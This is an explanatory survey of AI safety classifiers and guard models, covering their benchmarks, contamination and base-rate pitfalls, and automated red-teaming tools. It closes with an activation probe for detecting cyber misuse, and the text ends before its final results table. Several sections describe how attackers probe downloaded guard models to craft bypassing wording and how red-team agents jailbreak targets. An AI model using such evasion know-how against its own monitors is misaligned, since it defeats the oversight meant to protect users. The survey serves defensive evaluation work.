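*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama Guard performed much worse on disguised requests, or jailbreaks, than on direct prompts. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 70.5 out of 100 on direct prompts and 32.6 on jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2, which Meta built on Llama 3, did better on both but scored only 46.1 on jailbreaks.

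WildGuard is a guard model made by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 86,759 examples. Some come from the same Anthropic dataset that Meta used and some from chat logs, but most are synthetic. WildGuard's developers turned many of the synthetic examples into jailbreaks with WildTeaming, the method behind WildJailbreak. WildGuard scored 85.5 on the test jailbreaks, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4. Without the synthetic jailbreaks in its training data, WildGuard scored 77.1.

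WildGuard's third task is to report whether the model refused. Harm labels don't show this. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless. Developers need to tell them apart to know whether their model refuses too much.

WildGuard, used as a filter around the open-weight chat model Tulu 2 7B, cut the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%. Llama Guard 2 in the same role cut the success rate only to 53.1%. The attacks were WildJailbreak prompts, and WildGuard had trained on prompts from the same generator, so 2.4% is a best case. Fine-tuning Tulu 2 on WildJailbreak worked equally well (2.3%), so the filter is a viable alternative for a company that can't retrain its model.

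### Who writes the unsafe answers

A classifier that checks responses needs harmful responses in its training data, and safety-trained models rarely produce them. Meta could use an internal checkpoint to generate them, but most other developers rely on open-weight models.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team reports that the assistant versions of its models seldom produced unsafe text, so the team turned to base models such as Qwen2.5-72B. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant, which is usually when a model learns to refuse. Anyone can download the 72-billion-parameter base model, so other developers of guard models can do the same.

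Rao and colleagues used eight models to generate responses. Seven were open-weight, including three from the Dolphin series, which its maker trains to refuse less. They sent each prompt to the models with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse. GPT-4 then checked whether each answer followed the instruction, and the team moved mismatched answers to the right category. In the final data, 17,821 prompts each appear twice, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. This pairing stops the classifier from judging a response by its prompt alone.

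The method's weakness is that the harmful answers come from small or unpolished models. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their set of models can't cover every style of response. A guard model may be less confident when classifying fluent, technically correct harmful answers from much stronger models, which are the most important to catch.

### Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard

By Llama Guard 3, Meta had replaced its own six categories with a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. That version covers eight languages, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card. Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, can classify images together with text. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, in which many layers contain one block that processes all the input and sixteen specialised blocks that each process part of it. Meta removed the specialised blocks, which left 12 billion parameters,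 and fine-tuned the resulting model largely on the data for Llama Guard 3.

Meta reports modest results for Llama Guard 4. The model card, which NVIDIA hosts with its copy of the model, gives a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for English responses, and an average recall of 43% in seven other languages. According to the card, Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or beats Llama Guard 3 overall. But on seven public sets of English prompts, the Qwen team measured an average F1 of 75.9 for version 4 and 79.4 for version 3.

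Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, is a family of guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that covers 119 languages and dialects. The Qwen team trained them on 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as Meta labelled for the first Llama Guard. Votes among other Qwen models determined many of the labels. One variant judges a response token by token as the main model writes it, so a product can stop a harmful answer partway through.

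Qwen3Guard's most useful new feature is a third label, "controversial", for text that one product would block and another would allow. Few examples carried such a label, so the team split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then judged the other half, and the team labelled an example controversial when the pair disagreed. A developer can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

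The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest model on the English prompts, compared with 85.8 for WildGuard. But that average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each test set, and a developer has to pick a mode without knowing the correct labels. With one mode throughout, the model averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), hardly better than WildGuard.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, from the same month, took the idea of a policy in the prompt further. They are fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. They take any written policy and a piece of text, reason step by step about how the policy applies to the text, and give a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and start using it the same day. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI trained the internal tool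 on which the models are based by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts who applied a given policy. Llama Guard had also received its policy as text, but every label in its training data came from one policy with some categories removed.

OpenAI mentions two drawbacks. A conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

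### What is current in late 2026

The table lists the guard models in this line and two newer ones.

| Guard model | Released | Built from | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Six categories, editable in the prompt |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | June 2024 | Mistral 7B | 13 categories, fixed in training |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut to 12B | 14 categories, editable in the prompt |
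| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | October 2025 | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Fixed categories, strict or loose |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | Any written policy |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | Google's Gemma | Built-in or custom, with optional reasoning |
| Shieldstral (Mistral AI) | August 2026 | A 3.8B model | A yes-or-no question |

NVIDIA and Mistral AI have the most recent releases. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) combines a ready-made policy with the option of writing a new one. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) is still a public preview. A developer gives it a question such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and its score comes from the raw values z that the model computes for the tokens "yes" and "no":

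$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

This is close to Llama Guard's first-token score, without the reasoning that makes gpt-oss-safeguard slow. Mistral AI reports that it matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size.

IBM also keeps its Granite Guardian models up to date. Version 4.1 appears in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA. The comparison also includes Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, so these models are still in circulation, though all date from 2025 or earlier. The menu on the page for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a separate detector of prompt attacks, lists Llama Guard 4 and no successor. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation, the company's guardrail library supports Llama Guard 3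 but deliberately omits version 4, for reasons related to the newer model's image-processing software.

### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 prompts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tests 14 open guard models on 79,331 prompts from four public datasets, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. Llama Guard 4 missed two thirds of the unsafe prompts, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard missed three quarters. The table gives recall on each dataset for four of the models. The last column gives the false positive rate, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

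| Guard model | All unsafe prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 43,393 | 31,583 | 11,553 | 103 | 154 | |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 55% | 46% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 22% | 63% | 92% | 93% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 20% | 36% | 81% | 83% | 7% |

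In Harsh and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 4 caught more than 90% of the prompts from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of requests for seriously harmful help. This suggests a different reading from their conclusion that models such as Llama Guard are dangerously conservative. The two sets make up well under 1% of the unsafe prompts, while nearly three quarters come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web, which accounts for about 85% of Llama Guard's misses.

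Harsh and colleagues labelled that collection automatically, counting a text as unsafe if its highest toxicity score from Perspective, a service for moderating online comments, was above 0.5. Much of the result is about profanity and insults. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the prompts categorised as violence, 19% of those categorised as harassment and 12% of those categorised as profanity. The default categories in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* include neither profanity nor general harassment, so many of these misses are correct answers under Meta's policy. EthicalEye, a small toxicity detector in the same test, showed the opposite pattern, catching 92% of the profanity and 7% of the HarmBench requests. It would be a worse choice than Llama Guard for stopping people from getting help with weapons.

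Many of the labels were also borderline. About 57% of the "unsafe" texts in RealToxicityPrompts scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and 79% of the "safe" ones scored between 0.3 and 0.5. But the published figures imply that Llama Guard flagged under 30% of the texts that scored above 0.7, so borderline text isn't the main reason for its low recall. It appears to have ignored this kind of content altogether, as expected from its policy.

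Policy differences don't fully explain why Llama Guard 4 misses harmful content. It missed 37% of the human-labelled BeaverTails prompts, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard missed 7% or less. Harsh and colleagues had already removed the BeaverTails categories that didn't fit their definition of safety, and most of what remained was on subjects that Meta's policy covers. In Meta's own test, which used Meta's policy, Llama Guard 4 also missed 31% of harmful responses.

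gpt-oss-safeguard follows whatever policy it receives, so a policy mismatch is an even weaker explanation for its errors. Harsh and colleagues gave it policies written for their own categories, and it still missed 64% of the prompts in the violence category. The wording of those policies may partly explain the misses. When Artificial Analysis tested the same model, it followed OpenAI's instructions and wrote a page-long policy with definitions, examples and exceptions for news and fiction. The model's results always depend partly on how well the policy is written, so a company that adopts it has to learn to write good policies.

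Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on a policy choice, because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered its recall from 84% to 47% and its rank from first to tenth. Even people who follow the same written definition disagree about what is harmful. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and their agreement score on whether a response was harmful was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

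The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which model best blocks dangerous help, but it shows that a guard model with default settings may not enforce a company's own rules.

### 100 harmful requests in a million

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a missed harmful prompt worse than a false alarm. That may be true of a single miss and a single false alarm, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in a real product, so false alarms accumulate.

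Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of 10,089 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

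$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

On a benchmark like that of Harsh and colleagues, where 55% of the prompts are unsafe, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. In this service its precision is 0.9%, because a much smaller share of the requests is unsafe. A high F1 on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of how a guard model will behave in a product.

Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the service responds to them. If it declines to answer, 1% of harmless requests fail, which is annoying but perhaps tolerable. If it suspends accounts, nearly everyone it punishes is innocent. The 11% false positive rate on Llama Guard 4's model card would produce about 110,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, since Meta measured that rate on sensitive subjects and most people ask chatbots about other things.

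One remedy is to run two classifiers in sequence. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier that catches nearly everything relevant, and its reasoning model reviews only what that classifier flags. If the example had a second classifier that also had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first one's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. But the improvement would be smaller in practice, because when one classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the other is likely to flag it too.

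### Attackers can download the classifier too

An attacker can run an open guard model on their own computer, test thousands of versions of a request and keep the changes that lower the "unsafe" score. They can also use the weights to calculate gradients for an automated attack such as GCG. No company sees these attempts, so nobody can suspend the attacker's account or learn from the failures. The model card for Llama Guard 4 warns that adversarial attacks may bypass it. A week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the tools might give users a false sense of security.

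The usual reply is that secrecy is a weak defence. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Attackers can also probe a closed classifier by sending it requests and noting which ones it blocks, and a jailbreak developed on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. Secrecy also keeps out people who would report flaws. Harsh and colleagues could test 14 guard models on nearly 80,000 prompts because all of them were available to download. ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the release, argues in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that closed systems concentrate risk and that many more people can improve open tools.

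A classifier that works only while it is secret doesn't work very well, but publishing a guard model differs from publishing a cipher because a guard model has no key. When a cipher's key leaks, its owner replaces it and the system is secure again. When an attacker finds wording that makes Llama Guard score a harmful request as safe, that wording works against everyone who runs the same version with similar settings. A company can make its defenses less predictable by fine-tuning its copy on private data or by adding a second classifier that it doesn't name. It can also check the main model's responses. The attacker then needs a request that passes the prompt check and still leads the main model to write an answer that passes the response check, and the attacker has much less control over the wording of that answer.

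## Ten open classifiers tested on unpublished prompts

Most published scores for guard models come from public benchmarks, which the models' developers can download. If test prompts end up in a model's training data (contamination), the model may recognise them and score well even if it cannot classify new ones accurately. A developer can also inflate a score by training on prompts similar to those in the test, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls "benchmaxxing".

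*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote, which the models can't have seen. Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the highest share of any model, but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suspects contamination from public prompts in the training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Young advises companies that expect new kinds of attack to consider models whose accuracy falls little on new prompts.

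### Part of the fall is arithmetic

The new set has a much larger share of harmful prompts than the public one. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful and 10 are benign. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and either 500 or 600 benign ones. The benign count is unclear because Young's table of sources, which covers both sets, is inconsistent. Its rows add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them benign, but its printed totals are 1,445 and 510.

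The public set almost certainly had 500 benign prompts, because the published results fit the smaller number. Llama Guard 3 8B correctly judged 97.3% of benign prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones. Its overall accuracy would be 48.4%, the published figure, if there were 510 benign prompts, and 51.6% if there were 610.

With π again for the share of harmful prompts, R for recall and F for the false positive rate,

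$$\text{accuracy} = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

π is 62% in the public set and 93% in the new one. A model that blocks nothing has R = 0 and F = 0, so it would score 38.5% on the public prompts and 6.9% on the new ones. That is a fall of 31.6 points, more than Young reports for four of the models, even though such a model treats every prompt the same way.

Recall doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and benign prompts, and we can estimate it from the published figures. Qwen3Guard judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. At most 10 of those were benign, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. The table estimates recall the same way for each of the nine models in Young's comparison, which leaves out a community version of the original Llama Guard.

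| Guard model | Reported fall in accuracy (points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Benign prompts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | about 50% | 46–53% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | about 59% | 47–55% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | about 22% | 19–27% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | about 33% | 24–32% | 4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | about 82% | 43–50% | 12% |
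| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | about 48% | 22–30% | 6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | about 49% | 19–26% | 10% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | about 84% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | about 90% | 29–36% | 9% |

Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the class mix explains essentially all of its 26-point fall. The class mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because that model's recall dropped by more than 50 points. WildGuard and the larger Granite model also got much worse.

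The table also weakens the case for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The 3.3-8B version's performance fell far more, but it caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and misjudged only about a third as many benign ones. In 11.1% of its responses, the 3.2-5B model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Young writes that it passed only 12.5% of harmful prompts as safe. It caught only half, so for more than a third it apparently gave no verdict that the scoring software could read.

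### The new prompts are a different kind of prompt

The requests in public jailbreak prompts tend to be explicit. Young wrote most of the new prompts to sound professional, with 47 framed as research and 28 as corporate business. No model caught more than a quarter of the business prompts.

Some examples in the paper's appendix look harmless. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, another asks how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign against it, and a third comes from a customer who missed a refund deadline because of a death in the family. A guard model that allows these prompts is arguably right, and a late refund isn't on any of the hazard lists that guard models usually enforce. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but this shows only that they applied the same standard, and the models may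 have been built to apply a different one.

The new prompts therefore differ from the public ones in at least three ways: the models weren't trained on them, their style is different, and many are borderline. Any of these differences could have lowered Qwen3Guard's recall. The new set also has too few benign prompts to show whether a model that caught more of the harmful ones was better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones or just flagged professional language more often.

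### Contamination does happen

Other developers have found test data in their own training sets. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data included 899 of the 900 prompts in a public Polish test set, and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. The developers discovered this only when they audited their sources, and they excluded both sets from their results. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 21.3% of the test prompts in the Aegis-2.0 benchmark overlapped with the training data for a new guard model.

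Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists one of Young's public sources, a jailbreak collection published by a user called jackhhao, in the training data for a detector that was not one of the ten. Young didn't compare the test prompts with any model's training data, so it is unknown whether Qwen3Guard had seen them.

Overlap doesn't necessarily raise a score, either. *StepGuard* (2026) retrained its guardrail for AI agents without the training examples that used tools very similar to those in its benchmarks, and the results did not get systematically worse.

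### Tests that leave out whole sources

Researchers who train their own classifiers know what data they used, which makes their results easier to interpret. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, and trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In the usual test, he shuffled all the prompts together, trained on four fifths and tested on the rest. He then left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out.

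Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when the dataset was unfamiliar. For the six datasets that came with their own test prompts, leaving out the dataset lowered accuracy by between 1.2 points (97.9% to 96.7%) and 25.4 points (94.5% to 69.1%).

Fomin attributes the gap partly to the probes learning to recognise datasets. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises the formatting of, for example, a company's email archive can classify the emails correctly without using their content. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

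No attack appeared in more than one dataset, yet a classifier could still lose 20 points or more on an unfamiliar source. However, the audit didn't cover near-copies within a dataset, and those may have inflated the scores in the usual test.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) split nine public collections by source, training on four and testing on the other five. Their fine-tuned version of Gemma 2B caught 97.1% of attacks when they mixed all nine collections, but 66.5% when the test collections were new to it. A classifier based on word frequencies, which needs much less computing power, fell from 95.5% to 27.0%. A small model called Mamba scored 97.5% on the held-out collections, but the team seems to have used one trained version for every test, so it may have seen those collections in training.

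This design changes the kind of prompt as well as the source. The four training collections consist mostly of jailbreaks, while the five test collections, which include AdvBench and HarmBench, consist mostly of plain harmful requests. Fomin's results suggest that the kind of prompt matters a great deal. His probe caught 71.1% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench when he left one of the two out of training, and 44.6% when he left out both, along with every other plain harmful request.

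### The detector that fell from perfect to zero

Many of these studies report F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is 1 when a detector catches every attack without a false alarm, and 0 when it catches none. It also depends on the share of prompts that are attacks. In the held-out test by Majhi and colleagues, 97% of the prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.985.

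*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that the team generated with a language model, but 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark. Neves and colleagues present this as evidence of memorisation.

The detector is unlikely to have memorised the 50 prompts, because they were the team's own and it dates from 2024, though it may have been trained on similar attacks. It failed on the public benchmark, which is part of JailbreakBench, and Young counts JailbreakBench among the familiar public prompts.

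A simpler explanation is that Protect AI built the detector for a different task, finding prompt injections. Its model card says that it doesn't detect jailbreaks. JBB-Behaviors contains plain harmful requests with no injected instructions. Fomin tested the same detector on AdvBench and HarmBench, which also contain plain requests, and it caught none of them. It did catch 73.6% of jailbreaks, despite the warning on the model card. A zero on JBB-Behaviors is therefore to be expected from this detector, whether or not its training data was contaminated.

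### Later attacks and harder attacks

Malware researchers often test a detector on files that appeared after its training data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on jailbreaks that people shared online in 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, a far smaller decline than Qwen3Guard's. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to fool chatbots and didn't know about the detector. Many of the later attacks were also not new, because popular jailbreaks kept reappearing in the data.

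The malware tests by Joyce and colleagues, described earlier, separated unfamiliar attacks from evasive ones, and the evasive files proved much harder to detect. Combining both kinds in one "new" set would have hidden that evasion was the bigger problem, and Young's 145 prompts do combine them.

### How to separate contamination from difficulty

The evidence so far shows that classifiers often do worse on prompts from unfamiliar sources, by an amount that varies enormously between sources, and that Qwen3Guard misses most of Young's professionally worded prompts. It doesn't show that contamination is the reason.

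A better experiment would start with harmful prompts from a public benchmark and write two new versions of each. One version, a replica, would make an equivalent request in the same style but in fresh words. The other would put that request in a professional setting. Each would need a benign lookalike, so that a model couldn't do well by flagging everything that mentions research or business. The fall in recall then splits into two parts:

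$$R_{\text{public}} - R_{\text{professional}} = \left(R_{\text{public}} - R_{\text{replica}}\right) + \left(R_{\text{replica}} - R_{\text{professional}}\right)$$

The first bracket measures how much the model depended on having seen the exact prompts, and the second measures how much harder the professional wording is. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of the public prompts, 88% of the replicas and 35% of the professional versions, contamination would account for only 2 of the 55 percentage points it lost.

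Replicas can't fully settle the question. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a newly written test item may still follow a template the model has learned, which searches for matching text won't reveal. A developer can check by training the same guard model twice, once with the public collection and once without it or anything closely related, and running both on all three versions. Majhi and colleagues came close to this. When they trained Gemma 2B on a random sample of all nine collections instead of four, its F1 on the five test collections rose from 0.795 to 0.997. But the sample probably included many of the test prompts as well as others in the same style, so it's unclear which of the two helped. For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team is best placed to run the experiment because it has the training data.

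## Automated red-teaming with garak and Reflection AI's Beam

Young wrote 145 new prompts by hand, enough for a small test but far too few to train a classifier. Automated red-teaming can produce thousands of attacks.

### Attacker, target and judge

The basic method is a loop in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether the answer is harmful. The attacker uses the answer to revise the prompt, until one works or the attempts run out. PAIR, which WildTeaming used for comparison, works this way. Developers can train a safeguard on the successful attacks, and also on the failed ones, because a refusal is a useful example of a harmless response to a harmful request.

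Open-weight models suit the attacker's role because a red team can choose one with little safety training, or fine-tune one on attacks that have worked, as Hossain and colleagues did. A model with strong safety training may decline to write jailbreaks, and a company that sells access to a closed model may suspend a customer who keeps asking for them. Attackers do refuse in practice. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) analyses 15,507 attacks by another company's red-teaming agent, excluding the cases in which the agent refused to attack.

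Cost is the other consideration, since a single objective can take hundreds of attempts. Alfano and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the attacker in their comparison of attack methods. It uses 8 to 16 billion parameters per token, compared with 104 billion for the larger Kimi K3.

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind brought the method to language models in 2022, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies. The team also trained question-writing models by rewarding them when the chatbot replied offensively. These models succeeded more often but tended to settle on a few similar questions.

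Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, was designed to prevent that kind of repetition. It keeps a grid of prompts, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. At each step, the attacker model takes a prompt from the grid and rewrites it to fit another cell. The new prompt replaces the one in that cell if a judge finds it more effective. With ten kinds of harm and ten styles, the search has to fill 100 different cells, so it can't fill the grid with copies of one attack. Meta drew on the method when it produced safety training data for Llama 3.

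### What a garak scan can show

Several open tools package such attacks for others to run. One is *garak*, NVIDIA's vulnerability scanner for language models. Its makers compare it to Metasploit and to nmap, a program that finds the machines and open ports on a network.

A user first picks a generator, the component that connects garak to the model or application under test. Components called probes then send attack prompts. (These are unrelated to the probes that read a model's activations.) Detectors check the replies, some by searching for particular text and others with a classifier, and garak writes a report of how often each attack worked.

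A scan can show a company which published attacks work on its system, and repeating it after every update can show when an old attack has started working again. But garak mostly sends prewritten prompts, so a scan that finds no problems is weak evidence that the system can resist adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

The failures counted in a report also need checking against a sample of the replies. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman et al., 2024) compared garak with three other open-source scanners and found significant errors in how the tools decided whether an attack had succeeded. Some of garak's detectors only look for the usual wording of a refusal, so a confused or harmless reply can count as a successful attack.

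Other tools go beyond fixed prompts. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit that red teams can use to build their own attacks, including multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's Petri uses an auditor agent that talks to the target model over many turns and changes its approach as it goes.

### Attacking Beam to collect training data

Reflection AI, a startup, has used an agent of this kind to produce training data for a safeguard that protects Beam, its first model. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. Reflection AI published the weights on Hugging Face on 16 October 2026, as Deutscher reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (2026). According to FutureSearch, they come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

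In November, Alfano and colleagues described a probe that detects people using Beam for cyberattacks. This is hard for any classifier because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. For example, penetration testers and intruders both scan networks. Much of this work also takes place in long sessions where the model acts as an agent, using tools such as a command line to carry out a task in steps. The team therefore needed traces, which are complete records of these sessions, including the user's messages, the model's reasoning and every tool call and result.

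Each attack starts from an objective and a description of the computer system the target will work in. The team drew objectives from techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, and HackTricks, an online hacking handbook. Some objectives are harmless, so the data includes benign lookalikes from the start. Writing a patch is always classed as harmless and stealing passwords as harmful, while scanning a network can be either, depending on its purpose.

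The attacking agent can send messages, alter some of the tool results before the target receives them, or return to an earlier point in the session and try something else. Each saved trace contains one continuous path, without the abandoned attempts. The target's commands either run in an isolated container or another language model makes up the results. Made-up results are cheaper and can represent systems that would be hard to build, such as a power plant's servers, but in long sessions they may contradict what happened earlier.

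Alfano and colleagues compared the agent with PAIR on 100 harmful objectives, using Beam as the target. The agent achieved half of them within 30 queries per objective, while PAIR needed 131. After 256 queries, the agent had achieved 84% and PAIR 54%. These figures may be somewhat high for both methods, because the judge had up to 256 chances per objective to make the kind of error that inflates Best-of-N's results.

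The red team's traces make up only a third of the training data (17,212 of 52,387 conversations). More than half (27,994) is deployment data, and the other 7,181 conversations come from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake.

### Labels for parts of a conversation

Alfano and colleagues labelled parts of each conversation separately, because a single session might contain twenty harmless steps, one harmful request and a refusal. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. A judge model then answered a fixed set of policy questions about every chunk. If an answer was uncertain, it moved on to more specific questions or followed both possible answers, and it labelled the chunk only if every route led to the same verdict.

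This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks for training, of which 233,735 were labelled harmful. In the test set, the procedure produced no label for only 99 of 117,290 requests and responses, which is surprisingly few for a subject with such a blurred boundary. The test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels, so the results measure how well the probe agrees with this judge, not how often the judge is right.

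### A probe with 350,000 parameters

The probe, called the Iris Cyber Probe, reads the activations that enter one of Beam's layers, the one numbered 26. For every token, these are a list of 5,120 numbers, h. The probe reduces them to 64 features, z, and uses the features to update a memory, m, of 128 numbers. It then calculates a score, p, from the memory. In simplified form, with the constant terms left out, the steps are

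$$z_t = \mathrm{GELU}\left(W_z\,\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\right)$$

$$g_t = \sigma\left(W_g z_t\right), \qquad m_t = (1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1} + g_t \odot W_m z_t$$

$$p_t = \sigma\left(w^{\top} m_t\right)$$

The W's and w are weights that the probe learns, GELU is a simple non-linear function, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The gate g controls how much of each memory entry the new token overwrites. If g is near 0, the entry barely changes, which lets the probe carry information from an early message to a much later one.

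The probe has 349,697 parameters, about 94% of them in the first step (5,120 × 64 = 327,680). It uses roughly 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Beam uses about 46 billion by the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter.

A chunk's label covers many tokens, and most of the words in a harmful chunk are innocuous. If training counted every token equally, the probe would have to give high scores to words such as "the". Alfano and colleagues avoid this with a weighted loss, adapted from one that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed at Anthropic. If s is a token's score before σ is applied and y is the chunk's label, the loss for chunk c is

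$$L_c = \sum_{t \in c} \alpha_t\, \ell(s_t, y_c), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\eta}}{\sum_{j \in c} e^{s_j/\eta}}$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction, and α is its weight. The constant η, which is 0.1 for this probe, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a chunk of three tokens with scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight, the second 12% and the third almost none. In a harmful chunk, training therefore raises the scores of the tokens that already look most suspicious and leaves the rest alone. In a harmless chunk, it lowers the highest score, which is most likely to cause a false alarm.

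The probe needed chunk labels to locate harm well. The team trained the same kind of probe with one label per trace and scored both versions on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) that considers only false positive rates up to 10%. In three matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels scored about 0.90 at locating harmful requests, while those trained on trace labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65. Trace labels were slightly better for deciding whether a trace contained any harm.

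### 93.1% of chunks, 94.1% of traces

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three language models that read the text of the conversation. They set each monitor's thresholds on a separate validation set so that it flagged at most 5% of the benign traces there, or at most 1% in a stricter setting. Kimi K3 was the best of the three language models at the main setting. The table gives the results on the test set.

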